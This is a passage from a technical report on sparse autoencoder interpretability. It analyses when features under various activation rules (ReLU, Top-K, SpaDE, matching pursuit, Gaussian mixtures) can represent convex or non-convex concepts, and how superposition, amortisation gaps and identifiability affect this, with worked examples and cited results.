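Held-out data, meaning examples not used to choose the boundary, reveal the problem on the sphere. Any feature that is inactive at the centre is active on at most half of the sphere, and a group of features is active on no more of it than its most restrictive member. A boundary that fits all 1,000 training examples will therefore miss at least half of the new ones on average. With random labels, a boundary that fits the training sample perfectly does no better than chance on new points.

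A good held-out score gives an upper bound on the irreducible error. If a feature or group of features misclassifies 2% of new inputs, some convex region has an error of about 2% under the data weighting, and the best convex region does at least as well.

The linear classifiers that Tětková and colleagues trained provide such scores for human labels, because the region a linear classifier assigns to each class is an overlap of half-spaces (nine for spoken digits). On the last layer, a classifier for spoken digits was 64% accurate before the network was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on speakers absent from the training data to 99.89%, so the digits were then almost exactly convex at that layer. For the eight types of blood cell, fine-tuning raised accuracy on held-out images from 85.3% to 93.5%. The concepts were the same before and after fine-tuning, so convexity depends on the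 network and its training as well as on the concept.

These results favour convexity partly because fine-tuning pushes the labelled classes into regions that a linear classifier can separate. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of networks that never had a classifier for the concept. Zhang and colleagues' F1 scores are closer to that case because they come from test data and features learned without labels. The F1 of 0.768 for the tench means at least one convex region fits the concept that well.

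A low held-out score is harder to interpret, because the training sample may have been too small to determine a boundary in hundreds of dimensions, or the search may have missed a better region. Proving that a region is not convex requires a non-member that is a mixture of members, and a finite sample will rarely contain one. The Euclidean score avoids this problem by constructing the mixtures directly, but only the network can label them, because no person has seen an input that produces them.

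## How other activation rules change the shape of a feature

A ReLU feature is active on a half-space because its activity depends only on its own score. In some other encoders, features compete, so a feature's activity also depends on the other features' scores. With the Top-K rule and with matching pursuit, this competition can make a single feature's region non-convex. SpaDE, which Hindupur and colleagues designed for concepts that a single half-space cannot isolate, gives each feature a region that has many flat sides but is still convex.

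### Encoders as projections

Hindupur and colleagues describe these encoders in a common form. An encoder computes a list of scores $v$ from the activation vector and replaces it with the nearest point in a set $S$ of allowed outputs:

$$\Pi_S(v)=\arg\min_{\pi\in S}\lVert\pi-v\rVert^2 .$$

The three features in the report's opening example had scores (2.5, 1.5, −1). Different sets turn these scores into different activations:

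| Rule | Allowed outputs | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no negative entries | (2.5, 1.5, 0) |
| Top-K with $k=1$ | no negative entries, at most one positive entry | (2.5, 0, 0) |
| Sparsemax | no negative entries, entries sum to 1 | (1, 0, 0) |

The ReLU set restricts each entry separately, so the first entry of the nearest point depends only on the first score. With a limit on the number of positive entries, or on their sum, each entry can also depend on the other scores. Feature 2 has a positive score in all three rows, but it is active only under ReLU.

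Hindupur and colleagues argue that ReLU encoders assume flat boundaries between concepts, Top-K encoders assume that concepts lie at different angles, and SpaDE assumes that they lie at a distance from one another.

### JumpReLU and gated features

JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold $\theta_i$ and leaves scores above it unchanged:

$$a_i=\begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i>\theta_i,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

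A JumpReLU feature is active where its score $w_i\cdot x+b_i$ exceeds the threshold $\theta_i$, which is a half-space. An ordinary ReLU feature with the same weights and bias $b_i-\theta_i$ is active in the same half-space. The two differ only in the strength of the activation. With a threshold of 2, a score of 2.5 gives a JumpReLU activation of 2.5, but the ReLU feature with the shifted bias gives 0.5.

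Gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, compute one score to determine whether a feature is active and another to determine how strongly. In the standard version, both scores use the same direction, up to a positive scale, so the region where a feature is active is again a half-space. All the earlier conditions for single ReLU features and groups therefore apply unchanged to JumpReLU and standard gated features. If the two directions differed, the region would be the overlap of two half-spaces, which is still convex.

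### Top-K

A Top-K feature is active if its score is positive and fewer than $k$ other features outrank it. Suppose we fix which features outrank feature $i$. Each comparison with another feature $j$ then has a flat boundary, where

$$(w_i-w_j)\cdot x+b_i-b_j=0,$$

so the points that satisfy all the comparisons form a convex piece. The feature's region is the union of these pieces over every possible set of at most $k-1$ outranking features, and a union of convex pieces need not be convex.

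Zhang and colleagues give an example on a number line with $k=2$ and three features, whose scores are $1$, $x+2$ and $-x+2$.

| $x$ | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Score of feature 3 | Is feature 1 active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes |

Feature 1 has a constant score of 1, so under ReLU it would be active everywhere. Here its boundaries come entirely from the other two features. Both of them score above 1 only between −1 and 1, so feature 1 is inactive in that interval and active on both sides of it.

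The same construction lets one Top-K feature separate the earlier circle of radius 1 from the data within 0.3 of its centre, which no conjunction of ReLU features can do. The feature has a constant score of 1, and three competitors have scores $1.4-u_j\cdot x$, where the directions $u_j$ are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. With $k=3$, the feature is inactive only where all three competitors exceed 1, which is the inside of a triangle that contains all the inner data and none of the circle.

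A feature's region can be non-convex only if $k$ is strictly between 1 and the dictionary size. With $k=1$, a feature must outrank every other feature, so its region is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. When $k$ equals the dictionary size, ranking excludes no features and the rule reduces to ReLU.

Hindupur and colleagues reach the assumption about angles by leaving out the individual biases. Every boundary then passes through one common point, so moving an activation vector directly away from that point doesn't change which features are active. Zhang and colleagues keep the biases, which their one-dimensional example depends on. With biases, Top-K features can distinguish concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances.

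### What competition adds to the error and removes from it

For a group of features, let $P$ be the region where all their scores are positive and $Q$ the smaller region where all of them also make the top $k$. The difference $I=P\setminus Q$ is the region that the group loses to competitors. Zhang and colleagues show that for any concept $C$ and any weighting $\eta$,

$$\eta(C\,\triangle\,Q)=\eta(C\,\triangle\,P)+\eta(C\cap I)-\eta\big((P\setminus C)\cap I\big).$$

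The second term on the right is the weight of the members that the group loses, and the last term is the weight of the non-members that it no longer includes by mistake. Competition lowers the error when the non-members in the lost region have more total weight than the members.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the data are uniform from −3 to 3. Feature 1 has a positive score everywhere and loses the interval from −1 to 1, a third of the weight. Whether this helps depends on the concept:

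| Concept | Error without competition | Members lost | Non-members removed | Error with competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 and 1 to 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0 to 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| −1 to 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The identity relates two rules applied to the same scores. Training under different rules produces different scores, so we cannot use the identity to predict how a trained Top-K autoencoder compares with a trained ReLU autoencoder.

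Zhang and colleagues trained both Top-K and ReLU autoencoders on their two-dimensional clusters. The best single Top-K feature for a surrounded cluster had an F1 of 0.441, compared with 0.405 for ReLU, so the extra freedom of shape did little for single features. Groups of Top-K features improved faster as features were added. Three reached an F1 of 0.958, while seven ReLU features reached 0.887. On photographs and reviews, however, a single Top-K feature gave the best score for 12 of 15 concepts.

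### SpaDE

SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, gives each feature a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space. It computes the squared distance from $x$ to every prototype and applies sparsemax:

$$a=\mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d),\qquad d_i=\lVert x-w_i\rVert^2 .$$

Sparsemax replaces the scores with the nearest list of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. It subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen to make the total 1. A larger constant $\lambda$ widens the gaps between scores, so fewer prototypes remain active. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the penalty constant in the ReLU loss.

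Suppose the prototypes are at −2, 0 and 2 on a number line and $\lambda=1$. At $x=0.5$, the scores are −6.25, −0.25 and −2.25. The middle score leads by more than 1, so only the middle feature is active. At $x=1$, the scores are −9, −1 and −1, and the middle and right features each have an activation of 0.5. The middle feature is active from −1.25 to 1.25. This interval is bounded on both sides, so no single ReLU feature could pick it out.

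Hindupur and colleagues describe a SpaDE region as a union of convex polytopes, one for each set of features that can be active together. The union is itself convex. As with the nearest-prototype rule described earlier, the squared length of $x$ drops out, because adding the same number to every score does not change the output of sparsemax. The scores can therefore be replaced by

$$s_i(x)=2\lambda\, w_i\cdot x-\lambda\lVert w_i\rVert^2,$$

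which are ordinary linear scores with a bias set by the length of the prototype. Feature $i$ is active exactly when the threshold is below its score, which means that the scores above $s_i$ exceed it by less than 1 in total:

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\max\big(s_j(x)-s_i(x),\,0\big)<1 .$$

Each difference $s_j-s_i$ is a linear function of $x$ plus a constant, which makes its positive part convex. The sum of these positive parts is therefore convex too. The points where a convex function is below 1 form a convex set.

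The convexity limit therefore applies to SpaDE features and to conjunctions of them. Hindupur and colleagues claim in their plain-language summary that the polytopes in a SpaDE region "can warp and bend to match complex data manifolds". But following a bent shape takes several features, each covering part of it.

One SpaDE feature can separate a concept that would otherwise need a group of ReLU features. Suppose a finite group of ReLU features separates $C$ from $D$, with every point of $D$ strictly beyond at least one boundary by some fixed margin. We place a prototype inside the group's region and reflect it across each boundary to get the competing prototypes. A point is then closest to the first prototype exactly when it lies inside the group's region. If $\lambda$ is large enough, that prototype's feature is active on all of $C$ and on none of $D$. The earlier proof for groups provides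 the margin, so one SpaDE feature can separate a concept exactly when some finite group of ReLU features can. This assumes that we can place the prototypes for that concept alone. In a shared dictionary, the prototypes for other concepts also compete and can be closer to some points in the region.

SpaDE's activations always sum to 1, so each reconstruction is a weighted average of the decoder vectors plus the fixed offset. It therefore stays within the convex hull of those vectors, shifted by the offset. Hindupur and colleagues prove that this is less restrictive than it looks, because after rescaling, any finite dataset built from nonnegative sparse sums can also be represented with weights that sum to 1 if the dictionary includes an extra zero vector.

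### Tests on clusters, grammar and photographs

Hindupur and colleagues trained ReLU, JumpReLU, Top-K and SpaDE autoencoders on the six inner and outer clusters described earlier. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features had an F1 of 1 for an outer cluster but below about 0.5 for an inner cluster. Top-K scored somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE reached 1 on both.

Geometry explains only part of the ReLU result, because the trained features had a lower F1 than a half-space can reach. A half-space that includes an inner cluster must also include one outer cluster, but it doesn't have to include two. With the inner cluster at (1, 0), a boundary tilted by 30 degrees can include that cluster and the outer one at (1.5, 2.6) and exclude nearly all the other points. Half of the points it includes belong to the concept, so its F1 is about 0.67.

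The Top-K result also reflects how the autoencoders were trained. The clusters lie at six different angles, so six directions with $k=1$ would assign almost every point correctly, with each cluster's centre more than three standard deviations from the closest boundary. But Hindupur and colleagues tested values of $k$ from 4 to 64, which allow at least four features to be active for each point in a plane.

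In the sparsest settings, SpaDE had far fewer features that never activated than the other encoders. It could also overspecialise, and the activations of points in at least one cluster formed two groups. These differences were hardly visible in reconstruction error, because the four encoders had similar errors at most levels of sparsity.

A more realistic test used a two-layer transformer trained on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar. Autoencoders with 256 features were trained on its 128-dimensional activation vectors, with the parts of speech as concepts. SpaDE's best features had an F1 of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at different levels of sparsity for different parts of speech, so no single setting suited all of them. The comparison favoured the other autoencoders in one respect, because their results were the best from a range of penalty strengths,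 while SpaDE used a strength chosen on the synthetic clusters.

The test on natural images used DINOv2 and the ten classes of Imagenette. Each autoencoder had 200 features and was trained on about 200 million tokens. SpaDE had the highest-scoring features for every class and a perfect F1 for four of them: tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. Some of its features corresponded to parts of objects, such as fins, church windows and dogs' ears.

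Every SpaDE region is convex, so a perfect F1 means that a convex region matches the class exactly on the scored data. Non-convexity therefore cannot explain why single ReLU features did worse on those four classes. More likely, one flat boundary was not enough, or training put it in the wrong place. The experiment doesn't show that SpaDE would beat groups of ReLU features, which could in principle form the same regions.

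All these tests used mutually exclusive concepts, and the synthetic ones used round clusters, which suit an encoder based on distance. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not claim that SpaDE is the best encoder for every purpose. If the points of two concepts are closely intermixed, nearby prototypes will respond to both.

### Selecting features one at a time

A matching-pursuit encoder selects features in sequence instead of comparing all their scores once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an autoencoder on this older algorithm, which they call MP-SAE. The decoder directions $d_i$ have length 1. The encoder starts with the residual $r=x$, after subtracting a fixed offset, and repeats two operations for a set number of steps:

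$$j=\arg\max_i\, d_i\cdot r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-(d_j\cdot r)\,d_j .$$

Matching pursuit selects the feature that best matches what remains of the vector and subtracts that feature's contribution. The next selection depends on what is left after the subtraction.

Each operation is linear once the encoder's selections are fixed, so the inputs that lead to a particular sequence of selections form a convex region. But several sequences can include the same feature, and the union of their regions need not be convex. For example, take three directions in the plane, $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0.71,0.71)$ and $C=(0,1)$, and let the encoder take two steps.

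| Input | First selection | Residual | Second selection | Is $C$ active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | $A$ | (0, 2) | $C$ | yes |
| (8, 6) | $B$ | (1, −1) | $A$ | no |
| (6, 10) | $B$ | (−2, 2) | $C$ | yes |

The second input is the midpoint of the other two, so no ReLU feature or conjunction of ReLU features could reproduce this pattern. Costa and colleagues call such features nonlinearly accessible, because no single linear score of the original vector can detect them.

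After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the feature just selected. Its squared length falls by $(d_j\cdot r)^2$, so the error never rises as the encoder takes more steps. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates these classical results and notes that other sparse autoencoders do not guarantee such a decline. The residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the latest selection, although Costa and colleagues found that it was often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones too.

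The MP-SAE encoder is designed for hierarchies in which broad and narrow concepts have perpendicular directions but concepts at the same level may overlap. The synthetic test had 20 concepts: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. When concepts at the same level overlapped little or moderately, MP-SAE recovered the relations both within and between levels. The ReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders each distorted the relations either within levels or between them. MP-SAE also got worse when the overlap was heavy.

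On four image networks, with dictionaries 25 times as wide as the activation vectors, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other encoders at the same number of active features. This is evidence that sequential selection reconstructs vectors efficiently, but not that the selected features match human concepts more closely. Costa and colleagues also trained autoencoders on CLIP's joint representations of images and captions. Features from standard autoencoders tended to respond only to images or only to text, while many MP-SAE features responded to both. Costa and colleagues warn that the algorithm is greedy, so an early selection that looks good can lead to a poor overall description.

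### Regions without feature directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give up a single global dictionary and divide the activation space into overlapping Gaussian clouds. Their method, a mixture of factor analyzers, assigns each cloud $k$ a centre $\mu_k$, a weight $\pi_k$ and a covariance $\Sigma_k$, which describes how far the cloud extends in each direction. An activation vector belongs to cloud $k$ to the degree

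$$R_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_i,\Sigma_i)},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density. The method describes the vector by these degrees of membership and by its position within each cloud, along ten local directions.

If all the clouds had the same covariance, the boundaries between them would be flat. With different covariances, the boundaries can curve, and one cloud's region can surround another's. Suppose two equally weighted clouds on a number line are both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The narrow cloud is the more likely source of a point between about −1.57 and 1.57, and the wide cloud is more likely outside that range. The wide cloud's region is therefore non-convex, because it lies on both sides of the narrow cloud's.

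Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with roughly 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clouds on 100 million activation vectors from each layer they studied in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some clouds covered a single word, such as "in", and others covered a broad theme, such as films. A wide concept like emotions typically spanned several neighbouring clouds, so a person still has to decide which clouds to combine with "or", as with autoencoder features.

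The mixtures beat Desiderata-Based Masking, a strong method trained with labels, on five of eight tasks that involve locating the parts of a representation that control a model's answers. Shafran and colleagues also steered the models by moving activation vectors towards a cloud's centre. This beat steering with autoencoder features in most settings, typically scoring twice as high on their measure of coherence and fit to the concept. They also found that, on average, 75% of an autoencoder's active features were not directly interpretable from the context. These results support regions as practical units for controlling a model, but they do not isolate the effect of non-convexity, because the mixtures also differ from autoencoders in having centres and local directions.

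### The cost of competition

A ReLU feature's region depends only on its own direction and bias, so removing another feature from the dictionary leaves it unchanged. When features compete, removing one can change where the others are active. In the one-dimensional Top-K example, deleting feature 3 leaves only two features for two places, so feature 1 becomes active everywhere and its label would have to change even though its weights had not. In the matching-pursuit example, deleting $B$ makes $C$ active at (8, 6).

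The full description of a competing feature can also be very long. In a Top-K dictionary with 128 features and $k=4$, up to 341,504 different sets of features could outrank a given feature without excluding it, and each set can contribute a convex piece to its region. Many of these pieces will be empty, but the feature's own weights are not enough to determine which. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that a feature with a simple interpretation need not be computed simply or independently.

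Another drawback of Top-K is that it allows the same number of active features for every input. The members of a group larger than $k$ can never all be active at once. An input that needs more than $k$ features gets a poor reconstruction, and one that needs fewer may activate unnecessary features.

Hindupur and colleagues measured this with five Gaussian clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters had similar total variance but occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. Each autoencoder had 512 features. Top-K activated the same number of features, $k$, on every cluster, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. A $k$ large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster therefore activated more than 126 features on the 6-dimensional one, over 20 times its dimension.

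The other three encoders used more features on clusters with more dimensions and explained at least 80% of the variance for nearly all clusters and settings. At one setting, SpaDE's average number of active features almost matched each cluster's dimension. SpaDE's features also compete, so competition alone does not cause the problem. SpaDE uses sparsemax, which fixes the sum of the activations but not how many features are active.

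## How superposition interacts with the convexity limit

Superposition causes two problems for reading concepts from an activation vector. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, as in the pentagon of five properties. One vector can also have several sparse descriptions, and then the vector alone does not determine which properties are present. The convexity limit is a separate problem because it concerns the shape of the region a concept occupies.

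Elhage and colleagues noted both problems in 2022. They put the stored directions in the columns of a matrix $W$ and defined superposition as the case where $W^\top W$ is not invertible, meaning at least one direction is a weighted sum of the others. The relevant mathematics is compressed sensing, which studies when one can recover a long list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. They also warned that if too many properties are present at once, one activation vector can have several possible reconstructions.

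### Five directions in the plane

The following example uses the pentagon layout that Elhage and colleagues' toy network learned, but the example itself does not come from any of the papers. Five directions of length 1 lie 72 degrees apart, numbered anticlockwise from direction 1 at (1, 0). A property that is present has a strength between a minimum $a$ and 1, and for now only one property is present at a time.

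A single ReLU feature can isolate direction 1 only if that direction's minimum strength, $a$, is greater than $\cos 72^\circ$, or about 0.309. At strength 0.309, direction 1 gives the vector (0.309, 0), which is also the midpoint between directions 2 and 5 at full strength. Any feature active at that point is also active on direction 2 or direction 5. If $a$ is above 0.309, a feature with encoder direction (1, 0) and bias −0.309 isolates direction 1. If the strengths were instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, that feature would miss the weakest 31% of direction 1's examples, for an F1 of 0.82.

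Two features together isolate direction 1 for any positive $a$. Feature A has encoder direction (0.588, 0.809), feature B has (0.588, −0.809), and both have a bias of zero.

| Direction at full strength | Score of A | Score of B | Both active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.588 | yes |
| 2 | 0.951 | −0.588 | no |
| 3 | 0 | −0.951 | no |
| 4 | −0.951 | 0 | no |
| 5 | −0.588 | 0.951 | no |

Every score is proportional to the strength, so the last column is the same at any positive strength. In this example, interference therefore prevents the single feature, but not the group, from representing the concept.

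### Two directions at once

If two properties can be present together, some vectors become ambiguous. Directions 2 and 5 at full strength add up to a weaker version of direction 1:

$$d_2+d_5=0.618\,d_1 .$$

An input with properties 2 and 5 therefore has the same activation vector as an input with property 1 at strength 0.618, so no encoder can tell them apart. Choosing the sparser description gives property 1, but this is a guess about which input is more common.

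Counting the active directions does not always settle the matter. The vector (0.556, 0.190) has three descriptions that use two directions each:

| Description | Total strength |
|---|---|
| direction 1 at 0.494, direction 2 at 0.2 | 0.69 |
| direction 1 at 0.818, direction 3 at 0.324 | 1.14 |
| direction 2 at 1, direction 5 at 0.8 | 1.8 |

An L1 penalty favours the description with the smallest total strength. If we always choose that one, and strengths can be arbitrarily small, we can ask where in the plane direction 1 is in use. The answer depends on how many directions share the plane:

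| Evenly spaced directions | Where direction 1 is in use | What isolates it | Do some vectors have several descriptions with at most two directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a wedge of 240 degrees | two features joined by "or" | no |
| 4 | a half-plane | one feature | yes |
| 5 | a wedge of 144 degrees | two features joined by "and" | yes |

When four properties are represented as two pairs of opposite directions, two opposite properties at full strength cancel and look the same as no property at all. Elhage and colleagues' toy network arranged four of its properties this way at an intermediate level of sparsity.

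With three directions, every vector has only one description that uses at most two of them, but the region for direction 1 is not convex:

| Properties present | Activation vector | Is property 1 present? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at 0.25, 2 at 1 | (−0.25, 0.87) | yes |
| 2 at 0.25, 3 at 0.25 | (−0.25, 0) | no |
| 1 at 0.25, 3 at 1 | (−0.25, −0.87) | yes |

The middle vector is halfway between the other two, so no conjunction of ReLU features can include both of them and exclude it. The average of two sparse descriptions need not be sparse, and here it uses all three directions but produces the same vector as properties 2 and 3 alone. If the three directions were perpendicular in a three-dimensional layer, one half-space would isolate property 1. Superposition can therefore make a concept non-convex even when its sparse descriptions are unique.

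Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*: a boundary that is flat in terms of the strengths need not be flat in activation space. They distinguish between concepts that a network represents linearly, as directions, and concepts that a linear score can recover. For a million concepts with 100 present at a time, they estimate that nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear methods about 20,000. A typical language model layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. These estimates are rough because they set the unknown constants in the underlying formulas to 1.

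### The amortisation gap

Sparse coding, the older method behind sparse autoencoders, solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation vector. Given a dictionary $D$ whose columns are the stored directions, it finds the strengths $z$ that minimise the squared error of the reconstruction $Dz$ plus an L1 penalty on $z$. This is the same loss used to train a ReLU autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder instead learns one fixed rule that computes all the strengths in a single pass. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the loss in quality compared with solving each problem separately. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal sparse code for each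 vector.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a linear encoder followed by a ReLU cannot close the gap completely. Their theorem assumes that a layer with $M$ dimensions stores $N > M$ directions, and that any combination of up to $K$ directions can be active, with $K \geq 2$. It also assumes that the directions satisfy the restricted isometry property, a condition from compressed sensing, and that $M$ is at least $K\log(N/K)$. These last two assumptions ensure that recovery is possible in principle, so any failure is due to the encoder.

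The proof compares scores. Let $g_{ij}$ be the score of feature $i$ when only direction $j$ is active, at strength 1. Suppose for now that there are no biases.

1. When only direction $i$ is active, feature $i$ must return 1, so $g_{ii}=1$.
2. When only direction $j$ is active, feature $i$ must be silent, so $g_{ij}\le 0$.
3. When both are active, the score of feature $i$ is $g_{ii}+g_{ij}$. It must still be 1, so $g_{ij}=0$.

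The table of scores therefore has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is $N$. But the encoder computes every score linearly from a vector with $M$ dimensions, so the rank cannot exceed $M$, which is a contradiction. Adding biases does not remove the contradiction, because the bias of feature $i$ is the same in the first and third steps, so $g_{ij}$ must still be zero.

If only one of the three directions in the plane is active at a time, an encoder can use the directions themselves, because each has a harmless score of −0.5 on the other two. But if directions 1 and 2 are both active at full strength, features 1 and 2 each return 0.5 instead of 1. If direction 1 has strength 0.25 and direction 2 has strength 1, feature 1 has a score of −0.25 and fails to detect property 1.

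O'Neill and colleagues' theorem is about one feature per direction, whereas the convexity limit also applies to groups of features. The theorem also requires exact recovery of every allowed combination. Earlier work they discuss shows that a single-layer encoder can recover most randomly drawn codes if it starts close enough to the right dictionary. So the theorem proves that some error is unavoidable, but the error on typical inputs could be small.

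To measure the gap, they generated data with 16 directions in 8 dimensions and 3 directions active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between true and recovered strengths. When they trained encoders directly on the true strengths, the best encoder with a hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the standard one. This difference was slightly larger with 1,000 directions in 200 dimensions. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other methods.

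A hidden layer in the encoder can also remove the convexity limit, because a feature that depends on several ReLU units can activate on a non-convex region. O'Neill and colleagues tested such an encoder on the 768-dimensional activation vectors from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. Another language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which examples would activate the feature. The median F1 of these predictions was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for the standard autoencoder.

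Sparse coding also scored about 0.6, although in theory it should be better at recovering codes. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they trained it poorly. The test measures how easy features are to describe from their strongest examples. It cannot show whether the features match what the network stores, or whether non-convex regions made the difference.

### Encoder or dictionary?

A better encoder helps only if the dictionary contains the right directions. To separate the effects of the encoder and the dictionary, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained autoencoders on synthetic data in which certain pairs of concepts never appeared together, then tested them on those pairs. The task was to predict whether one concept's strength was above 0.5.

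The FISTA algorithm starts with all strengths at zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, setting small values back to zero. With the true dictionary, it was about 97% accurate on the new combinations for every number of concepts from 50 to 10,000. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave it a trained autoencoder's dictionary instead, it recovered the concepts hardly any better than the autoencoder's own encoder did, because the learned directions were too far from the true ones.

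This agrees with one of O'Neill and colleagues' results. In their tests, optimising the strengths separately for each input gave the highest score when the dictionary was known, but gave little advantage when the autoencoder had to learn it. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between estimating strengths and updating directions, did better in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests with up to 500 concepts. It was 92% accurate on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the activation vectors. With thousands of concepts, it too failed to find the directions.

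The advantage was much smaller on Gemma-2-2B. Across eight text classification tasks, average accuracy was 95.8% with classical dictionary learning, 95.6% with the raw activation vectors and 94.6% with a Top-K autoencoder. These tasks did not test new combinations of concepts, because no public dataset holds out such combinations in a controlled way.

### When sparse codes are unique

Even a perfectly learned dictionary may not determine the codes. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove this by constructing a dictionary for which any continuous sparse encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs every vector equally well with different active features.

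The simplest version allows two active features and has four dictionary entries in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two entries and also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. If strengths can be negative, either pair can describe every vector in the plane. A ReLU autoencoder's strengths are nonnegative, so both pairs can describe a vector only if it lies between the last two entries.

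The construction is extreme because all the dictionary entries lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the number of features that can be active at once. With 40 active features in a 768-dimensional layer, the whole dictionary would span at most 40 dimensions. The theorem proves that learning the dictionary is not always enough, but it does not show that trained dictionaries have this defect.

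The restricted isometry property rules it out. A dictionary has this property if, for some $\delta$ below 1,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$. Suppose two codes with at most $k$ active features produced the same vector. Their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $D$ would map it to zero. If the inequality holds for all $z$ with up to $2k$ nonzero entries, this is impossible unless the two codes are identical.

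Checking the property for every combination of features is impractical in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for each set of features active on either of two inputs in the data. They prove that two autoencoders that meet this weaker condition have nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the features. They assume that both autoencoders reconstruct almost every input accurately and that features occur in varied enough combinations and strengths. Any remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. While translating the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it.

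Agreement between training runs does not prove that the features are the ones the network uses, since two runs can agree on the same wrong answer. But if the runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong about which features are active. Nelson and colleagues measured agreement as the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching the two dictionaries:

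| Autoencoder | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Also trained towards the isometry condition | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Also with a five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The synthetic data had 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Their strengths could be negative, which put the standard Top-K autoencoder at a disadvantage. Once the dictionary was good, the main obstacle was encoding in a single step, and using five steps almost removed it.

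On the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the encoder being difficult to train. The evidence that a more powerful encoder recovers the right codes therefore comes mainly from synthetic data.

### A layer without superposition

If no stored direction is a weighted sum of the others, one ReLU feature can isolate each property, even if the directions are not perpendicular. Suppose a layer stores two properties along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A feature with encoder direction (1, −0.75) and no bias has a score of 1 on the first direction and 0 on the second, so its activation is exactly the strength of the first property. Interference, ambiguous descriptions, and the non-convexity that arose with three directions in the plane all disappear.

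The convexity limit remains for concepts that combine properties in other ways. In the XOR pattern, two properties lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the concept applies when exactly one is present. An input with both at half strength lies midway between two examples of the concept, so no conjunction of ReLU features can separate it from them, even though the layer has no superposition. Zhang and colleagues' theorems concern only sets of points, so they hold regardless of how many directions the network stores.

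Removing superposition from a layer of fixed size could make more concepts non-convex. A network can make "exactly one of the two" convex by computing the answer and storing it along its own direction, as a later layer might do for the museum discount. Without superposition, a 768-dimensional layer has at most 768 independent directions, so fewer such concepts could have their own direction.

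## Feature splitting, absorption and hierarchical concepts

Most of the evidence points to the sparsity penalty as the cause of feature splitting, since it favours narrow features whether or not the broad concept is convex. Splitting could also be a response to non-convex concepts, because several narrow features can together cover a shape that no conjunction of features fits, but this explanation has less support.

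### Covering a ring with several features

Take the earlier ring, a disk of radius 1 with a hole of radius 0.5, under a uniform weighting. The best convex region is the whole disk, with an error of 0.25. Now place $m$ half-spaces evenly around the centre, each with its boundary just touching the hole, and join them with "or". All of them are inactive only inside a regular polygon drawn around the hole. The union therefore misses only the corners of the polygon that stick out beyond the hole, and its error is

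$$\frac{m\tan(\pi/m)}{4\pi}-\frac14 .$$

| Features joined by "or" | Error | Average number active on a covered point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.163 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.026 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 0.006 | 3.2 |

Three features already fit the disk better than any conjunction does, and their regions do not overlap inside it. A closer fit makes the regions overlap, so more features are active on each input and the code is less sparse.

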